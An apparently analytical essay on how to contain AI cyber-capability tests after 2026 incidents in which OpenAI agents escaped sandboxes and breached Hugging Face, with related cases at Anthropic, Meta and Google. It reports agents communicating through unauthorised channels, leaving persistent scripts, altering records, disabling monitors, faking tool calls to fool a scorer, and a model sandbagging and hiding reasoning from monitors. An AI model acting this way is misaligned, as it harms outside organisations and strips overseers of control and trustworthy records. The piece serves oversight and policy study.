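Before the attack, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitoring on many training runs for its frontier models and on a significant majority of its internal coding use, but not on the ExploitGym evaluations that led to the breach. The company had focused monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, where capable models had access to tools, sensitive systems or networks.

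With the other safeguards off, only a monitor would have been designed to detect what the model was trying to do when the sandbox failed. But the sandbox probably made the evaluations look safer than they were. The agents had tools but no approved route to the internet, so a monitor might have seemed less necessary.

Monitoring may also have fallen short during training. The message board began in training runs in May, and OpenAI has not made clear whether its monitors covered those runs. If they did, they either missed the behaviour or raised alerts that led to no effective action. If they did not, OpenAI was not monitoring some of the training in which its models learned to communicate through unauthorised channels.

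In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it extended the rule to all tool use. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, at the end of October, monitoring covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra, all internal use of Codex, and "most workloads" for models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. A tester working with a model at Sol's level should therefore confirm that a particular run is monitored.

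### Would the new monitor have caught the attack?

OpenAI claimed in August that its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. In October, it said it had replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

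These times are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's chronology. An agent first reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on July 8, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's servers first disclosed credentials. An alert half an hour later would have given far more than 30 hours' warning. OpenAI may have counted from another escape, on the night of July 9, but that alert would have come after agents broke into the Modal customer's application that morning. OpenAI says the warning would have given staff time to intervene "well before our models were able to access external services". That may be true of Hugging Face, but not of every service the agents reached.

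The replay also benefited from hindsight, because OpenAI had deliberately improved the monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour involved in the attack. Detecting the attack in the same records is a useful check that the improvements worked, but it is weak evidence that the monitor would detect an attack that looks different. OpenAI has not said how many false alarms the monitor would have raised across the tens of thousands of other agents, and staff who receive hundreds of false alarms a day will start to ignore them. METR did not check any of this, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from the investigation.

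Paging the security team might not have ended the run either. OpenAI received a real alert about these agents on June 27, understood much of what it meant and let them continue.

The September 20 escape is better evidence, because nobody knew in advance what the monitor would have to find. A model in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to reach the internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The new system can therefore catch a real escape quickly, which OpenAI had failed to do in July. But one success doesn't show how often the monitor catches escapes, since those it misses may never become public.

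Stopping the model took much longer. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and that the model kept running for two and a half hours after the monitor flagged it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) gives the same length of time but doesn't specify whether it starts at the escape or the alert, which were at most 15 minutes apart.

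### Rules for stopping a run

Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, the monitor pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they have not confirmed a problem. On June 27, the run continued even though the responders had confirmed the suspicious activity.

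Half an hour may still be too long, and OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes between detecting a problem and issuing the alert, which is a target and not a guarantee. A run could continue for about an hour after detection without anyone breaking the rule. On July 11, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after its server first disclosed them. Fifteen systems ran Mythos 5's package in about an hour. A deadline for people to respond works much better against an attack that builds up over days than against one that does its harm in a single step, so the most dangerous actions need a safeguard that blocks them before they happen.

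Even so, a pause within an hour on July 19 would have come about an hour and 40 minutes before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. But the new rule might not have led to a pause. The alert that day concerned unusual account activity, which might not have counted as severe enough. Responders also linked it to ExploitGym only later, and they could not have paused the right runs until they knew which ones were responsible. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt runs across the company by the type of work, agent or evaluation, which would let responders stop a whole group of suspected runs at once.

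OpenAI is also specifying who may stop a run, isolate a system, notify an affected organisation and approve a restart. This matters because the person who sees an alert may not feel entitled to interrupt expensive research. The right to approve a restart deserves as much attention as the right to stop. OpenAI effectively halted the misuse of its package service on July 5 by taking the service offline, but cyber tests resumed two days later without a full understanding of what had happened. A sensible rule would require whoever approves a restart to read every earlier alert about the same evaluation.

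OpenAI eventually wants to shut runs down automatically when severe problems occur. In the shorter term, it is working on a system that ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond quickly. Automatic shutdown will sometimes end a harmless run, but in a capability test the tester can usually run the task again.

The failure in September shows why a tester should try the shutdown before relying on it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made since July were not enough. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed it on October 1. In the exercise with the imaginary bakery, the tester could have a harmless program imitate an escape and measure how long the last process takes to stop.

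Ending a model's process doesn't remove the scripts and accounts it has created. In July, an agent installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. The script could have kept running after that agent stopped, and other agents could have given it instructions. On OpenAI's own systems, its responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also found another version of the research model still running on July 29, six days after they had reported the whole family shut down. A tester therefore needs a list of every copy of the model and every outside account it has used, or the attack may continue after the test appears to be over.

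Cleanup and later investigation both depend on reliable records. METR found that agents had altered some records of their runs, so testers should keep the evidence where the model cannot reach it. Monitors need the same protection. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that agents doing internal coding work have switched off or weakened their monitors.

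### When the reasoning becomes harder to monitor

A model can also evade a monitor by leaving its intentions out of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the company's internal monitors missed.

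Undetected underperformance is a particular problem for capability tests. If a model deliberately failed some of its hacking tasks, the monitor would give the developer no reason to distrust the low score.

There is little evidence that Astra does this on its own. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to hide, and the company has found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary text. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

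However, if Astra reveals less in its reasoning, a monitor that relies on that reasoning could flag it less often even if it misbehaved just as much. For example, if each model misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would appear twice as safe. OpenAI's other alignment tests make it unlikely that this explains the whole difference, but the number of flags alone can't show how much of the improvement is real.

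Some outside experts are more worried about future models than about Astra. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that these experts fear other companies will take the technique further, until people can no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project forecasting group, has urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

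OpenAI wants to keep models' reasoning readable but accepts that it also needs ways to check alignment that don't depend on that reasoning. For now, a tester should still read the chain of thought, because it reveals a lot about a model that isn't trying to hide what it is doing. But if a chain-of-thought monitor raises no alerts, that is weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than it was for Sol. A tester running Astra should therefore rely more on network and machine alerts, which don't require the model to write down what it is doing.

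## Controlling who may run a model without its safeguards

Besides monitoring runs and shutting them down, a developer can restrict who may start them. In 2026, five groups could run frontier models with some deployment safeguards off.

A developer's own researchers have the widest access, and they can misuse it without meaning to. Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new rules require. Automated training jobs start far more runs than people do, and no person decides on each one. Testing contractors and government institutes such as AISI receive models before release. CyberScoop reports that AI companies have also given government researchers access to their classifiers and training data. Vetted customers include the security defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme and the partners who use Claude Mythos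 5 without its cyber safeguards.

A developer's researchers usually work on machines that the developer controls, but outside testers often run the developer's model on their own networks. The developer and the tester can then each assume that the other has checked the connection.

### One company's model on another company's network

This happened at Irregular, the contractor for the tests in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations. Anthropic supplied the models and the prompt, while Irregular built the simulated companies and the network. The prompt's statement that there was no internet access was about Irregular's machines, so Anthropic could not know whether it was true without checking them.

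Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. It lists several checks that could have exposed the problem, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and reading more of the transcripts and network logs. It also decided to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is sensible because neither company waits for the other, but it doesn't settle who should have made each check.

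Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one test, which measured whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but this time it missed a little-known website. It points out that the instructions gave the internal addresses of the model's target, and that nobody told the models to attack the real site. Anthropic says the prompt set no limits on where to look. Both can be right, since giving a model an address to start from doesn't put everything else off limits.

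Irregular's working conditions also made the fault hard to spot. It typically runs thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours. It says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer's order of 3,000 runs would have only about a 26% chance of including an incident. Irregular worked for several developers, so it had the best chance of noticing a fault that affected them all.

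Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario and argues that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents, but Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also criticises Irregular for giving no dates and naming nobody responsible for the repairs. The dates matter because Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in an environment from the same contractor, which means that faults of this kind went unnoticed for about six months.

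Irregular also argues that the attack on the real website shows nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, since most frontier models could easily have exploited the site. This is fair about capabilities but less convincing about behaviour, because the great majority of runs stayed inside the simulation and Anthropic's replays found large differences between models that had strayed outside it.

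Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

### The incidents at Meta and Google

The same contractor's tests also led to attacks by models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. In August 2026, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). In a statement carried by The News, it said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another organisation's service. Irregular replied, in The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, that this was the "exact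 same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Both explanations concern the network, and neither company explained why the model attacked what it found there.

Google's case became public six weeks later, although the test took place in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini got into protected systems at three companies. In one run it guessed passwords until one worked, and in two others it used login details it had found in public code repositories. Google says Gemini mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped after identifying them as belonging to real companies. Google reports no damage and does not regard the behaviour as misalignment.

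ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. The checks worked less well than this suggests, because Gemini stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems, and the isolation had failed completely. Anthropic was also reassured at first when its research model stopped by itself, until replays showed that the model usually carried on. Google would need similar replays to show that Gemini stops reliably. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, as saying that the events highlight the importance of training models to act responsibly.

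When four developers rely on one contractor, a single mistake can expose all of them, but a warning can also spread quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on July 27, and Irregular contacted OpenAI two days later. If any of the four had tested the connection earlier in the year, it might have prevented the other companies' incidents as well as its own.

It is probably fairest for each party to check what it supplies, and for the developer to confirm that the sandbox is isolated before handing over a model with its classifiers off. The developer can refuse to provide the model until it sees evidence that the sandbox works. The contractor may find it harder to insist on a delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that evaluators work under contract to the companies whose models they assess, and that no independent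 regulator checks the test environment.

### Anthropic's conditions for resuming outside tests

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. On August 31, it announced that the tests had resumed under new conditions. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these conditions, which it also follows internally.

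By default, these tests must run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the interface the tester uses to reach the model, and the keys to that interface must be kept outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this set-up before every evaluation. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

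Before the evaluation, the tester should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this closely. The sandbox has no internet connection and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. The tester also has to confirm that the task is solvable.

The prompt must also list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and phrase the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment. A live monitor given this scope must read the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes beyond the scope, the monitor must end the run and alert a person.

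If Irregular's tests had met these conditions, the network check alone would probably have prevented the incidents. But Anthropic does not explain how it will confirm that a tester has made the check. If the tester only reports that the sandbox is offline, Anthropic will again be relying on a claim about somebody else's network. Because the model runs on Anthropic's own servers, Anthropic could withhold it until a small program in the sandbox had tried to reach the internet, failed, and sent that result to Anthropic through the one permitted connection.

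AISI has also restarted most of its evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, October 1, 2026) reports that AISI has tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests.

### Controls on access, and which ones are in force

Testers can also draw on outside proposals. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance on preventing and handling incidents during training and evaluation. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt", much like the records software companies keep of which version they installed, how they configured it and who approved it.

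The table separates measures that organisations have put in place from those that they have only planned or recommended.

| Control | In force | Planned or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Register of permitted configurations | Certification of training environments at Anthropic | Clearer set-up documents at Irregular; the receipt proposed in SC Media |
| Approval for each run | Case-by-case approval for live web pages at OpenAI | Approval by senior leaders, in the US guidance |
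| Network check before the model starts | A condition of Anthropic's outside tests | A check before agents restart, in the US guidance |
| Expiring access | Fewer permanent accounts at Anthropic, with no expiry rule described | Single-use infrastructure, in the US guidance |
| Restricted weights | The research model locked down at OpenAI | Closer control of channels for copying weights, in the US guidance |
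| Requirements that rise with capability | Monitoring at OpenAI for models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's review of how it identifies higher-risk outside tests |

A register would list the combinations of model, missing safeguards, network and users that a developer allows. For the imaginary bakery, an entry might let two named testers run one version of a model on an offline network until Friday, with its classifiers off and its safety training intact. Software would block any run that didn't match an entry. This would prevent people from accidentally using weaker protections, which Anthropic is worried about.

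Anthropic already does something similar for training. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before Anthropic could use it again.

A good register would also make later investigations much easier. After its first search missed the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further incidents of similar severity. A register of which runs had been online would have saved most of this work, but only if it recorded the results of network tests, because a register of intended settings would have listed all the faulty runs as offline.

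Developers have published little about who approves these runs. In a letter of August 7, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta who may authorise a model to run with reduced cyber refusals, and by what criteria. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the US guidance recommends starting or resuming a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. No leader can study thousands of runs in two or three days, though, so it would be more practical for a person to approve each configuration and for software to check every run against the approved configuration.

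Approval can also become a formality. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer. Approvers should therefore have to record why they overruled a warning, so that someone can check their decisions later.

If access expires automatically, accounts that testers may forget about after a test will stop working. Art Gilliland, who runs the identity security company Delinea, warns in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* against giving AI agents the permanent privileges that human accounts often have. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. A tester could go further and issue credentials that work for only one run, unlike the shared ones that OpenAI's agents used on the package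 server.

Restricting access to the weights is the strongest of these controls, since nobody can run a model without them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had carried out most of it, and cut off researchers' access. Responders at first missed one version. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the US guidance also warns about unmonitored inference. An agent that can run a model outside the monitored system has also escaped most of the other controls.

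Requirements that rise with capability keep costs down, because a developer doesn't have to monitor a weak model as closely as Astra. OpenAI's monitoring rules work this way, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the threshold. New models pose a practical problem, because the developer needs to know a model's level before running the test that measures it. The cautious solution is to apply the strictest requirements until the results are in.

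A threshold could also be set too high to cover some dangers. Claude Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models in Anthropic's July disclosure, yet it did the most serious damage. All three relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Irregular usually runs an existing model alongside the new one for comparison. The older model may not need the most expensive monitoring, but it still needs an offline sandbox.

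### The defenders whose requests the guardrails blocked

Strict controls on access can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found during the July attack. Its security team wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried frontier models from commercial providers, submitting large numbers of real attack commands, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

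Hugging Face complained that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The same weakness makes production classifiers unusable in a capability test, because a record of an attack contains the same commands as the attack. OpenAI's agents were running with their classifiers off when they attacked Hugging Face.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days, so the refusals probably didn't change the outcome much. A smaller company might have had more trouble, because GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, and running a model that large takes expensive hardware and people who know how to set it up.

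SC Media quotes Hugging Face advising other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. The advice is sound, although the company hosts open models and so has an interest in recommending them. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and any stolen credentials from leaving Hugging Face's systems.

### Vetted access

Developers mainly address this problem through vetted access. The developer checks in advance who a customer is and what work they do, then loosens the safeguards for that customer's account. These checks supply the information that a classifier can't get from the text. OpenAI was already planning a trusted partner system for known groups when ITPro reported on the company's efforts to prevent malicious use. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and encouraged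 other defenders to apply.

The main practical weakness of this access is that defenders have to apply before they know they will need it, and many small organisations won't. Hugging Face needed it while investigating the intrusion but received it afterwards. Developers could reduce the problem by granting temporary emergency access within about an hour, though attackers would certainly try to get it by posing as victims. An impostor would gain much less if the looser settings only covered analysing existing logs, not writing new exploits.

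Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, told ITPro that if providers' guardrails keep hindering incident response, more companies will switch to models without such controls. Vetted access gives them a reason to stay, but defenders who use a hosted model still have to send sensitive logs to the provider.

Vetting also addresses only one danger, that a criminal will get a model's help. In the incidents of 2026, the people running the models were trusted employees, contractors and government testers, none of whom had asked for an attack on outsiders. A bank's security team could pass every identity check and still lose control of an agent. This risk is particularly relevant to the partners who use Mythos 5, the model that did worst in Anthropic's conduct tests. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing safety practices for those partners, who already had access to the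 model.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls applies to open weights unless the person running the model chooses to adopt them. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and modify the model. A user who downloads it needs no account that the developer could suspend and no approval that could expire. The developer can't switch on a classifier or monitor on the user's machine, or recall downloaded copies after discovering a danger. A user with enough skill can also train away the model's refusals.

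That freedom made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face, and it is equally useful to an attacker. Access controls on closed models therefore protect the public from misuse mainly while those models are better at hacking than open ones. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities its agents showed in July soon. After that, a criminal would have less reason to seek vetted access or steal weights. Developers would still need the controls for their own tests, because most of the harm in these incidents came from models that the developers' own staff or contractors had permission to run.

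## Writing rules that cover runs outside the released product

Most of the controls described so far are voluntary, so developers could drop them. A company policy, a law or an agreement between companies could make them compulsory, but such rules apply only once something triggers them. The trigger is usually public release, use inside the company, training, or the model reaching a certain level of capability.

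A rule that takes effect at release can work for product safety, but it comes too late for a capability test. Suppose a law requires classifiers on every model that the public can use. A developer lets a new model attack the imaginary bakery in March and releases it in June. The developer obeys the law by switching the classifiers on in June, even though the model had the same abilities and fewer safeguards in March. The law would never apply to a model that the public can't use, and OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

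A lot can go wrong before a model is released. When OpenAI let some employees use its long-running model, the model failed in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

The other triggers have gaps too. A benchmark run may not count as "internal use", because no employee is using the model to get work done. A rule about training doesn't cover tests of a finished model. A rule triggered by a model's capability level may apply too late, because the developer may not know that level until the test is over.

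### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The main company rule for the July test was the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It covers any "new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. An important agent that only employees use can count as a deployment. If OpenAI expects a model to pose a severe risk before release, it picks a point for review during development.

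If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have security controls during development. OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse only if it deploys the model externally, and safeguards against a misaligned model (one that causes harm by its own actions) only for "large-scale internal deployment". If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans".

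OpenAI would probably not have called a benchmark an internal deployment, even at the large scale of tens of thousands of agents. The company has since described internal deployment as employees using models for practical work.

The framework also calls for the kind of test that these requirements do not cover. To estimate what an attacker could get from a model, OpenAI evaluates a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", which may have to be a separate variant. The passage on this version sets no conditions for containing it.

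OpenAI had foreseen the danger in general terms. The framework warns that a model with High cyber ability that can also act alone for long periods might bypass sandboxing or monitoring, which could then undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. But the matching safeguard was tied to large-scale internal deployment, so the warning did not clearly lead to extra protection for a test.

The framework also sets a very high threshold for harm, as it aims to prevent the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The breach of Hugging Face caused far less harm, so a reviewer could have applied the framework correctly and still approved the test.

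The guideline for a Critical model is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. This response may have complied with the framework, since OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra was Critical and was raising its security standards at the time. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations that senior leadership can reject. A board committee oversees the decisions.

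Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI intends the revision to unify its safeguards across training and deployment.

### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a much earlier trigger. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to the period before deployment,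 arguing that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

A safety case for the bakery exercise might claim that the model cannot affect anybody outside the test network. The tester would support this with a list of every service the model can reach, the results of attempts to break out, and proof that the monitor can stop a run. To write such a case for the July test, OpenAI would have had to explain why a package service that agents had already taken over once was safe to use again. The responders who had investigated the June alert could have pointed out the problem if asked.

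*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese business journalist 卜, describes the procedure in OpenAI's guidelines for challenging a training run's safety case. Another member of the team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, and the people running the training must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. If a problem that could invalidate the case later emerges, such as a new vulnerability, OpenAI activates a plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings after the investigation.

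These are good rules, and the single veto is unusually strong. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not internal or external deployment. The July runs were evaluations, so a rule triggered by training would not clearly have covered them either. OpenAI does want tamper-proof records of evaluations as well as training, but these would not stop a run. The proposal was also partly a goal, since OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

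By November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and had described a broader system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The system divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. This fills much of the gap, but testing, like training, belongs to the research stage, so the review at the end of that stage comes after many of the riskiest tests. Those tests need a check before they start, which a safety case could provide if OpenAI required one for evaluations too. The reviewers are still OpenAI's own, and its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but this wording doesn't require review.

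### How far the laws reach

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, deals with internal runs more directly than most rules do. It has been in effect since January 1, 2026, according to TensorFeed. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

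Other duties in SB 53 depend on deployment. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model, but giving a model to an outside party mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. Anthropic could therefore send an unreleased model to Irregular, the testing contractor, without first publishing that report.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU's rules. The risk process it describes covers models released outside the company. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox has gotten around oversight in any ordinary sense, but "in some cases" leaves OpenAI a lot of room to decide which internal runs count.

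The EU AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks once a model is on the market, including risks that come from developing it. The two models in the July test ran the same benchmark on the same infrastructure, but they might have fallen under different rules because GPT-5.6 Sol is a public product and the research model was not. The Act probably didn't cover the research model, which carried out most of the attack.

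The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, adds reporting deadlines. A signatory has five days to make its first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, which would help with internal runs only if auditors could examine tests as well as released models, because released models have their classifiers switched on.

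The White House accord of September 2026 could cover more than any of these laws, but nobody can enforce it. Six technology companies signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed in the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls", a phrase that isn't limited to released models.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, applies only to Anthropic. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the policy's pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. A company that sets itself a demanding rule can remove it when it becomes inconvenient.

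### The July test under each rule

The table applies the main rules to OpenAI's decision to resume its cyber tests on July 7, 2026. Where a rule came later or covers another company, the remaining columns describe what it would require of a similar test.

| Rule | Did it apply? | Required beforehand | Who would have checked | What had to be reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | In part | Security controls for a High model | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Results for major deployments |
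| OpenAI's safety cases | No, proposed in September | A safety case, if the run involved training | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Findings after a serious incident |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | No, covers only Anthropic | Anthropic's own safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic's risk reports |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably for GPT-5.6 Sol, probably not for the research model | Assessment and reduction of systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | Serious incidents |
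| California's SB 53 | Yes, to OpenAI's internal use in general | A published framework covering that use | No outside check before a run | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety rules | State officials, after the fact | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| White House accord | No, signed in September | Internal controls | An outside auditor | No legal duty |

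None of the rules in force in July required anyone outside OpenAI to confirm that the sandbox worked before the agents started. OpenAI could comply by having a general process for managing risk, even if nobody used it to examine the package service.

It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the attack under SB 53 either. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, none of which occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

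The July agents came close to this. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained tool calls that agents had faked, so the record showed one command while the computer ran another. ExploitGym was designed to test exploit-writing, not deception, so the exception for tests probably wouldn't apply. But in the cases METR saw, the fakes were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer, not at people at OpenAI. OpenAI could reasonably argue that this wasn't deception of the developer, though California could reasonably reply that the scorer was part of the developer's controls.

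If the attack did count, the 15 days would have run out around August 4, because OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents were responsible. OpenAI announced the attack on July 21, so a stricter law would not have sped up its disclosure much. Such a law could have made more difference to Google, which saw no need to announce Gemini's break-ins.

### An attack that nobody ordered

Hacking laws punish people who hack intentionally. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The UK's Computer Misuse Act requires intent and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. In July, agents often wrote that they were doing something out of bounds, but a prosecutor can't charge a model. OpenAI's employees could be charged, but there is no sign that any of them wanted Hugging Face attacked, so a prosecution would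 probably fail. A developer that kept running a test after learning that its agents were attacking outsiders would have a much weaker defence.

One way around this is to classify the conduct as if a person had done it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does this in its definition of loss of control, which includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. Computer intrusion isn't on that list, but the definition would still partly cover the July attack because it also includes a model evading its developer's controls.

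Civil liability doesn't always require intent. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Both claims rest on general law that applies whether or not a model has been released. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, so the testing itself is part of the alleged wrong.

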